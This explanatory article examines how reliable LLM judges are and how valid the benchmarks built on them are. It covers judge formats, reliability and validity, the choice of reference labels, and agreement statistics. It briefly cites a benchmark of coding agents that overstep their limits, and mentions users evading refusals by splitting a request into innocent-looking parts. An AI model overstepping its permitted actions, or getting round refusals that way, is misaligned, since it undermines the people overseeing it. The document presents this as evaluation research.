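# The reliability of LLM judges and its effect on benchmark validity

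## What an LLM judge is, and what reliability and validity mean

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts, usually ones written by other language models. Its decision on one item, such as "pass", "4 out of 5" or "A is better", is called a verdict. Researchers turned to LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot tasks have no single right answer that a program can check. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, now combine hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one score, which readers treat as a fact about the model. How far they should trust that score depends first on how the judge handles a single answer.

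### One item, from question to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged two chat models' answers to an arithmetic problem. The problem was to find the total price of five books at $20 each, three at $30 each and two at $45 each. The correct answer is $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295, and neither showed any working.

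The judge's prompt is a text template. It begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and lists the criteria, which include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The model is told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It is also told to write a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format (one letter for each assistant, a third for a tie), so that a script can extract the verdict from the reply. Below these instructions, the script inserts the question and the two answers, but no answer key.

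GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295, called the second answer accurate and declared it the winner. When given the same question on its own, GPT-4 answered with the correct total, $280. Zheng and colleagues attribute the grading error to the influence of the answers in the prompt, which seems the most likely explanation.

What counts as a mistake depends on what the prompt asks for. Here the prompt asked which answer was better, and $295 is closer to $280 than $115 is. Someone could defend the verdict while rejecting the reasoning behind it, although a tie looks fairer, since both answers are wrong. If the prompt had instead asked whether the second answer was correct, the same reasoning would have passed a wrong answer, and nobody could defend that verdict.

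### Judge formats

The bookstore prompt is an example of pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. The main drawback of this method is that the number of pairs to judge grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs on every question, and forty make 780.

In single-answer scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then one whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so the judge has to decide how much clarity makes up for an inaccuracy. Zheng and colleagues also expected that single scores might miss small differences between answers and would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But some uses need an absolute grade. *RealMath-Eval*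 (2026), a study of judges that mark human solutions to mathematics problems, lists uses such as reward modelling, where the scores are used to train another model, and educational feedback, where a student wants to know how good her proof is and not just whether it is better than a classmate's.

Rubric scoring replaces the overall impression with a checklist. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge scores ten separate dimensions of each long answer, including whether the result is correct, whether the answer spots the legal issues, how well it applies the rules to the facts, and its terminology. School examiners have long scored this way, and the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education in the United States lists it as "analytic" scoring, as opposed to "holistic". Anyone can see where an answer lost marks, but the judge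 has ten chances to make a mistake on each answer, and somebody has to decide how to combine the ten marks.

The last format, comparison with a reference answer, puts an answer key in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, for twenty verdicts. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 under the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 had produced the reference answers itself beforehand, without seeing the candidates, so the improvement didn't come from outside knowledge. Twenty verdicts from a 2023 model are weak evidence of any current judge's error rate, but they do show how much the format alone can matter.

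These formats can be combined. The BenGER judge, for example, scores a single answer using both a rubric and a reference solution. Single scores can also be converted into pairwise verdicts by comparing the scores of two answers to the same question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this to compare its pointwise and pairwise judges directly. Reference answers aren't always available, and the study omits its reference-based settings for one dataset that has no suitable ones.

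The bookstore question didn't need a judge, because a program could compare the final number in each answer with 280. This method is called exact match, and GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, uses it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 3.1% relied on a judge alone. The sample stops in 2024, so it can't show how common judges are now.

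A program can replace the judge when the designers can list the acceptable answers in advance, or when they can run a test that shows whether an answer is correct, as with computer code. A program cannot easily score one of the tasks in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, because thousands of quite different posts would be acceptable. Even when the correct answer is known, a script that looks for the digits "280" will fail an answer that spells the number out in words. Designers sometimes fix this by having a language model extract the final answer first. Bean and colleagues advise checking that extractor for errors too, since a language model then decides part of the score again.

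### From BLEU to MT-Bench

Before LLM judges, researchers scored open-ended text mostly by counting matching words. BLEU, built in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human translation of the same passage. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Both take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can give a high score to a sentence with the wrong meaning and a low score to a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "the bank raised interest rates", the sentence "the bank never raised interest rates" contains all five of its words, while "borrowing costs went up at the lender" shares only "the".

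In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) measured how much this mattered. They used news summaries that people had already rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and calculated how closely each automatic metric's ranking of the summaries matched the people's ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Three versions of ROUGE averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, while G-Eval, their own method, reached 0.514 with GPT-4 as the judge. Its margin over the best earlier method was much smaller, since UniEval, a language model trained specially for the job, had reached 0.474. G-Eval also needed only a prompt, with no reference summaries or training.

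The prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence from 1 to 5. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps, which go into the prompt as well, and then fills in a score. Liu and colleagues noticed that judges give whole numbers, and often the same one again and again, which produces a great many ties. So they took a weighted average over the possible scores:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

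Here sᵢ is each score on the scale and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives it. A judge that gives 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4 therefore returns 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the team ran each prompt twenty times and estimated them from how often each score appeared.

The study with the bookstore sum made LLM judges popular. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The headline result was that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, 85% of the time compared with 81%. Both figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and the changed verdicts count as ties, agreement falls to 66% between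 GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Random guessing would score 50% under the first count and 33% under the second.

The 80% figure describes one model from 2023, though people still cite it as a reason to trust judges in general. The answers that model compared came from systems as unequal in ability as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Raw agreement also makes a judge look better than it is, because some of it happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and found that correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every one.

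### Construct, reliability and validity

People who design exams and psychological tests worked out a vocabulary for this kind of problem long ago, and height is a good way into it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write each reading of a person's height as the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Suppose the person is 170 cm tall. Three readings give 169.6, 170.3 and 169.9, because the tape tilts or the reader's eye is slightly off. This is called random error, and it goes in both directions, so the average of many readings settles on 170.

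Now suppose that somebody has cut the first two centimetres off the tape. The readings scatter as before, only around 172. This is systematic error, and one can write it as a constant b on top of the random part:

ĥₙ = h + b + εₙ

The average now approaches h + b, so averaging a thousand readings will give 172 very precisely. Judge bias is systematic error in a judge's verdicts, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove it either.

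Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should make no difference. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a standard handbook, describes it as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. By this test, the cut tape measure is as reliable as a whole one, but it is not valid for measuring people's height.

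Shepard (2016), a scholar of educational testing, reports the definition that the main American professional bodies agreed on, which is that validity is how far evidence and theory support a reading of the scores for a proposed use. The same instrument can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The cut tape adds two centimetres to everyone's measurement, so it is useless for ordering trousers but fine for finding out who is tallest. Errors that vary from person to person can also change the ranking. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Similarly, a judge that gives every answer an extra half point preserves their ranking, but one that gives it only to long answers can place a long answer above a better short one.

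A construct is the property that an evaluation sets out to measure. Height is an easy case because it is visible, but most constructs of interest are not, including intelligence, socioeconomic status, and the helpfulness of a chatbot. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats every capability of a language model as an invisible construct. Researchers have to define such a construct and then find something observable to stand in for it. They can check a doubtful tape measure against a better one, but for helpfulness the closest equivalent is a group of human raters. In the MT-Bench study, human raters disagreed with each other on about one pair of answers in five, even with ties excluded.

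Writers on LLM judges often use "reliability" more loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes accuracy and resistance to bias in it, and the study of long-form judging measures "judge reliability" as agreement with reference judgments. In testing, most of this is called validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, keep the older division, in which random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. The narrow usage is better here, because otherwise readers may take "reliable" to mean accurate when a judge only repeats its mistakes.

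### From an answer to a claim

In a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, a model produces answers, the judge gives a verdict on each one, and the benchmark's designers combine the verdicts into a score. Readers then interpret the score as a claim about the model.

In MT-Bench, a model answers 80 questions and a follow-up to each, GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the model's score is the average. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations that users had shared, scored 6.39. A reader would naturally conclude that Vicuna-13B is the better chat assistant.

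Each step can go wrong. A verdict may be mistaken, as with the bookstore sum. The average may rest on too few questions to separate two models, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Or the score may be sound but not support the claim based on it. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They interpreted this as a sign that a little training had taught the model a style that GPT-4, and probably people too, preferred. Anyone who took the higher MT-Bench score to mean that the model knew much more would have been wrong, even if every verdict matched a human rater's.

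The chain separates three questions that discussions of judged results tend to run together.

To check whether a judge scores answers correctly, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they have chosen to treat as correct. These labels may come from people or from a known answer.

Even if every verdict is right, a benchmark may not measure what it is meant to measure, because of its questions, its criteria or the way its scores are combined. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence on this point. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that experts dispute, such as a definition of "harmlessness".

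Even an accurate benchmark score may not show that a system is safe. Suppose a benchmark sends a model 500 dangerous requests, a judge marks each reply as a refusal or not, and the model refuses 495. Even if the judge made no mistakes and the requests are a fair sample of what a malicious user might type, whether the system is safe to release depends on things the score doesn't measure: how much damage the other five replies could do, whether a user could get the same help by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, and what else the system can access once it is in use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, relays a related warning that serious safety problems can persist in models while their general capabilities improve. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their MT-Bench study largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity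 into a single number.

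## Choosing the labels a judge is checked against

Checking a judge requires deciding who supplies the reference labels, how many labels to collect for each item, and which items to label. Each choice limits what a good result can show.

### Experts, ordinary users and known answers

Some labels come from a known answer. JudgeBench, a test set for judges, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric Match* that it concentrates on knowledge-heavy subjects, where people's stylistic preferences could mislead a judge. A judge that does well on JudgeBench can tell right answers from wrong ones on questions of that kind, but a program could often score those questions without an LLM judge. Trusting the judge on open-ended questions because of this result means assuming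 that the skill carries over, which these labels can't test.

Preference labels, such as the human votes on MT-Bench, record which of two answers someone liked better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter their own question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Voters don't have to check the answers for errors, so someone who trusted the $295 answer to the bookstore problem would have voted for it. A judge that matches such votes can predict what these voters like, which is useful to a company choosing its chatbot's tone. But matching them is weak evidence that the judge would detect a wrong drug dose.

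Researchers built RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, to test reward models. Each prompt comes with one answer labeled "chosen" and at least one labeled "rejected". The designers make sure the chosen answer is better, for example by pairing working code with a buggy version. Agreement with the labels shows that the judge can detect the differences the designers introduced. But "better" can mean correct in one pair and safe in another, so a high overall score doesn't establish that the judge is good at assessing either correctness or safety.

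When there is no answer key, a judge is usually checked against ratings from either experts or ordinary people, and the choice can decide the result. SummEval, the set of rated news summaries on which G-Eval reached its 0.514, has both. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) rated each of its 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote from 100 articles, from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including fluency. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with each panel separately. Depending on the criterion, the judge's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07, or almost none, with the crowdworkers.

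The crowdworkers were probably not careless, because they agreed with each other quite well: one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either, because the three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Using a stronger judge didn't help. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never got much above 0.05.

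Narayanan then looked at what the ratings varied with. The news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, and the system that wrote the summary accounted for only about 1%, which is what chance would produce. In the experts' ratings, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. The crowd's labels therefore can't show which system writes the best summaries, however consistent they are. This doesn't prove the experts right, and expertise may not be the cause of the difference, because the experts also rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. The result also comes from one dataset and one family of judges, but it is enough to show that a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete without specifying which humans.

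### Giving the judge the raters' task

Even labels from the right people can test a judge only if it does the same task as the people did. SummEval's raters saw five summaries of an article together and scored fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues compared these instructions with the prompts in three later studies that used the ratings to check LLM judges.

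G-Eval's prompt reworded the definition of fluency to include spelling, punctuation and word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3. A second study kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, and also tried a scale from 1 to 100. A third study gave no definition and asked the judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. None of the three showed the judge five summaries at once.

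Changing the scale probably matters least, because scores on a 5-point scale can correlate highly with scores on a 100-point scale, although a three-point scale forces many ties. Changing the procedure seems more serious. A person who sees five summaries side by side may give one a 4 because the others are worse, while a judge that reads one summary alone has nothing to compare it with. If the judge's scores then correlate poorly with the raters' scores, nobody can tell whether the judge is bad at judging fluency or was judging something else.

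A similar mismatch arises when a script combines several of a judge's decisions into one label. Suppose a final label needs three decisions, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time (0.95³), so checking the decisions individually would overstate the reliability of the final labels. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) avoids this by checking the final labels used to calculate its headline figures. Its six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two language models, and it reports agreement with each group separately. This is sensible because a language model rater may make the same mistakes as the judge.

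### One label per item or several

With one label per item, a budget of 300 labels covers 300 items. But when the judge disagrees with a label, the label may be a mistake, or people might split evenly on the item. Several labels per item let researchers tell these cases apart and measure how often people agree with each other.

That last figure is the usual yardstick for a judge, but it is easy to misread. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.70 with each other, and the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 0.72 with the majority of people. It looks as though the judge is as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues then split the items by how far the people had agreed:

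| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement than that | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other only on the items where people disagree. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a third rater who flips a coin is bound to agree with one of them. In a dataset with many such items, even random labels can seem to agree with people reasonably well.

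The comparison in the second row slightly favors people, who score 1.00 there by construction. The raw disagreement rate is more informative. The judge gave a different answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed. Errors are hardest to justify on these items, so the results for them are worth reporting separately. The model is old, so the 11% is no guide to current judges, but the effect of mixing clear and unclear items doesn't depend on the model.

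Averaging human ratings also makes a judge look more reliable than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores matched the average of three human ratings better than the human ratings matched each other. The study attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual quirks. A fair test would compare the judge and one human rater, each against the average of the remaining human raters.

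Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test for judges that needs at least three human labels per item. It draws three of the labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how well the three agree before and after the swap. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, a judge passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, that the swap raises disagreement by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt. They passed in 95 when each used the best of five prompting methods, but that count is generous because every judge got several attempts.

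A judge that passes the test can stand in for a typical member of that group of raters, but the group may still be measuring the wrong thing. Omar and colleagues recommend the test where human agreement is at least 0.2, and agreement among SummEval's crowdworkers is well above that, at about 0.5.

### When competent people disagree

Collecting more labels does not always settle a disagreement. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether an edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. When an edit only added a phrase that identified something more precisely, one annotator said it strengthened the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never said so. That annotator agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main batch of items, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions did not cover whether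 naming a thing more precisely counts as claiming more.

Chen and colleagues excluded these kinds of edits under a rule they had set in advance. That is honest, but it leaves the judge untested on cases that will still appear in a benchmark. If the instructions lack a rule for such cases, it is better to add one and relabel the items.

Some items have more than one defensible rating even for a single careful person. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. For example, whether a joke is toxic may depend on who is telling it to whom, and the item doesn't include that information. Most labelling tasks still require the rater to pick one answer, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable.

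Suppose that 20% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable for the joke, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the raters who would accept either split evenly under forced choice, 35% of the labels will be "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". The same split could come from raters who are all certain. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't in general be worked out from forced choices unless the task tells raters how to choose when they would accept either label. A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this joke, since 20% + 30% = 50%, but would leave it up if they relied on the forced-choice labels, because only 35% of those are "toxic".

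Forcing raters to choose one answer also affects which judge looks best. Two judges may consider the same answers reasonable but pick different ones when made to choose, so forced-choice agreement partly measures whether a judge breaks ties as people do. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. They had no human response sets for these tasks, so they measured how judges resolved unclear items and tested a range of assumptions about how people do. The 31% is the worst result across those assumptions, not an estimate of the typical loss.

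Their practical advice doesn't depend on that figure. The easiest fix is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and say exactly when to use it. Failing that, raters can give response sets, though this takes them more effort. If forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both forced-choice labels and response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the experiments. If that isn't possible either, they suggest comparing the spread of the judge's answers with the spread of the human answers, instead of reducing each to a majority vote.

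All of this assumes the aim is one fair verdict per item. If different groups of people see an item differently and the evaluation is supposed to reflect that, averaging their labels removes those differences. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller group within it, and they suggest running the test within each group.

### Labels that surface form gives away

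A correct label can still be a poor test of a judge if the judge can guess it without understanding the answers. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to recover the labels in five public sets from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters. On the four sets of paired answers, the predictors were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers singly, so it has no comparable figure.

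| Label set | Source of the label | Pairs | Labels recovered from surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Chosen or rejected | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Chosen or rejected | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Chosen or rejected | 3,981 | 54.7% |

RewardBench is an example of how this happens. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers knew that judges tend to favour long answers, so they tried to keep the chosen answer from being longer than the rejected one. In the released set, the chosen answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs. Length therefore still helps predict the label, but in the opposite direction, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs.

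Such a set can reward the worse of two judges. Suppose each judge can tell which answer is better in half of the pairs. On the other half, the first judge guesses at random, so it scores 75% overall. The second picks the shorter answer, and it scores about 80% if the shorter answer is better as often in those pairs as in the whole set. The second judge is no better at evaluating answers, and it would be the worse choice on a benchmark where the better answers are usually longer.

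Nobody arranged the pairs in MT-Bench, yet its labels are the easiest to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues can't say whether the labels are faulty or people prefer answers of a certain length and look. If people do have that preference, a judge that follows surface form is predicting their votes correctly, and the mistake is to read the votes as a measure of accuracy. If the 67.4% can be compared with the 81% agreement between MT-Bench's human raters, surface features alone close more than half the gap between random guessing and a human rater.

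Chen and colleagues conclude that high agreement is not evidence of valid evaluation, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. A judge couldn't have scored 90% on RewardBench using length and punctuation alone. The predictors were also trained on each set, an advantage that a judge working only from a prompt doesn't have. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could try a predictor on a different set, it did much worse. The more modest conclusion is that a judge's score should be compared with the score of a rule that only counts words, measured on the same labels. If that rule scores 60%, a score of 65% shows very little about the judge.

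RM-Bench, whose labels were the hardest for judges to recover, suggests a way to build better label sets. It has each answer in three styles and pairs answers across styles, so that the better answer is sometimes plainer and sometimes more elaborate than the worse one.

### Which items to label, and how many

Public sets can help rule out a bad judge, but a judge's accuracy on them may not hold for another benchmark's questions and models. Checking that requires human labels for a sample of the outputs the judge will score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives three rules: choose the items at random, adjust the judge's prompt on different items, and collect at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. Random choice allows the result to be generalised to the unlabelled items, whereas labelling only the odd-looking verdicts would reveal many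 errors but little about the error rate. The prompt should be adjusted on different items because a prompt revised to fit 50 labels will agree with those labels better than with new ones.

Thirty items is a low minimum. If a judge agrees with the labels on 80% of n randomly chosen items, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is ±14 percentage points for 30 items, ±8 for 100 and ±4.5 for 300. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test, but each item needs at least three human labels, so 100 items require at least 300 labels.

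How to split a labeling budget between more items and more raters per item depends on how much raters disagree. On clear-cut questions, a second rater mostly repeats the first, so the money is better spent on more items. When raters differ a lot, the case for more raters is stronger. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found, using ratings of toxicity and conversational safety, that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results.

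Random selection can favor some kinds of item over others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the judge score everything and people score a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The analysis then has to weight each kind of item by its share of the benchmark. Suppose 80% of a benchmark is arithmetic, where the judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and 20% is travel writing, where it agrees 60% of the time. Fifty labels from each part would give a raw agreement of 77.5%, but agreement on the whole benchmark is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

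Metric Match, the method of Unell and colleagues, uses other language models to choose which items people label. These models score every item, which is cheap, and the method calculates how closely the judge agrees with them over the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the labeling budget allows. People label only the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the full-set figure. The hope is that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

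Unell and colleagues tested this on summaries, stories and medical texts, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels out of 300 items. The method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67 with experts paid $500 an hour and spending five minutes on each label.

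Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of the settings tested. But it came closer to the truth in only 53.8% of single trials, and someone validating a judge will normally run it once. The gain probably comes from avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample, and in single trials it had nearly disappeared at 50 labels. The method also fails when agreement between models is a poor guide to agreement with people, and checking this requires the human labels the method is meant to save. It seems worth using when each label is expensive and the budget is a few dozen at most. With 100 labels or more, random selection is simpler, and the usual methods for correcting a benchmark's scores with human labels depend on it.

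## Measuring agreement between judge and reference labels

The simplest way to compare a judge with the reference labels is raw agreement, the share of items on which the two match. But a useful judge and a poor one can have the same raw agreement, depending on what share of the answers should pass.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose a judge and a human expert each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail, and they agree on 90. Of the other ten, the judge alone passes five and the expert alone passes five. In a balanced set, where each passes 50 answers, they agree on 45 passes and 45 fails. In an easy set, where each passes 90, they agree on 85 passes and 5 fails.

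Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and reference labels each kept the same number of passes but in random order. In the balanced set, pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the easy set, pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

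The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which passed five of the ten easy-set answers that the expert failed, a false-accept rate of 50%. Raw agreement stays high because most of the answers are good and the judge passes nearly everything.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Balanced set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do judge and label match? | 90% | 90% |
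| Cohen's kappa | How far is that above chance? | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| False-accept rate | What share of bad answers does the judge pass? | 10% | 50% |
| False-reject rate | What share of good answers does it fail? | 10% | 5.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | How well does it recognize good and bad answers, counting both kinds equally? | 90% | 72% |
| Youden's J | How much of a true difference between two models shows up in its scores? | 0.80 | 0.44 |

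Kappa and J are equal here only because the judge and the expert pass the same number of answers. In general, kappa depends on the share of good answers as well as the judge's error rates. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but 0.59 if 90% are. Kappas from benchmarks with different pass rates are therefore not directly comparable.

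The effect is strongest with rare labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared several LLM judges with human raters. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 in the file-reading category, but −0.01 and −0.02 in two categories where violations were rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values largely to this rarity. If a person flags one run in 100 and the judge flags a different one, they agree on 98% of runs, but kappa is −0.01. However, when both flag so few runs, a negative kappa almost always means that they flagged none of the same runs. The judge therefore probably missed the violations that people found, though there were too few to show whether it usually misses such violations.

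Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its labels are skewed, and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 0.80 in both of the sets above. AC1 is 0.80 in the balanced set and 0.88 in the easy one, so the judge that missed half the bad answers scores higher. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. Reporting the false-accept and false-reject rates avoids the problem, since neither depends on the proportion of good answers.

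### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the average of two rates: the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50%, however easy the set. Youden's J contains the same information on a different scale:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

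balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

Their argument for J starts from what benchmarks use judges for, which is comparing models. Suppose a model's answers are bad on a share x of the questions, and write a for the judge's false-accept rate and r for its false-reject rate. The judge then reports a failure rate of

y = (1 − a)x + r(1 − x)

If two models have different values of x, the reported difference between them is J times the true difference. For the judge in the easy set, where J = 0.44, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as 4.4. This assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, and Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge biased towards certain models would violate this.

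Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 answers, 83 of which violate a safety policy. Judge A misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable answers. Judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and they call it the better judge.

That seems right for catching violations but is less clear for comparing models, because J indicates how large a gap between models will look but not how much random variation surrounds it. The standard error of a reported rate y is √(y(1 − y)/n), which grows as y approaches 50%, so a judge that raises many false alarms also adds noise. Dividing J by √(y(1 − y)) gives 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, so they would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between models.

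In another of the paper's examples, the choice reverses. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are violations. One judge catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while the other catches 40 and raises none. Balanced accuracy slightly favors the first judge. But when the violation rate is near 20%, the first judge would need about a third more answers than the second to detect the same small difference in that rate.

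Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates usually have more similar error rates, so the advantage of balanced accuracy might be smaller among them. Balanced accuracy is a sensible first filter, but the choice between judges with similar scores should depend on their two error rates and the expected failure rate.

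### When verdicts are scores

Kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher say how far apart two labels are:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

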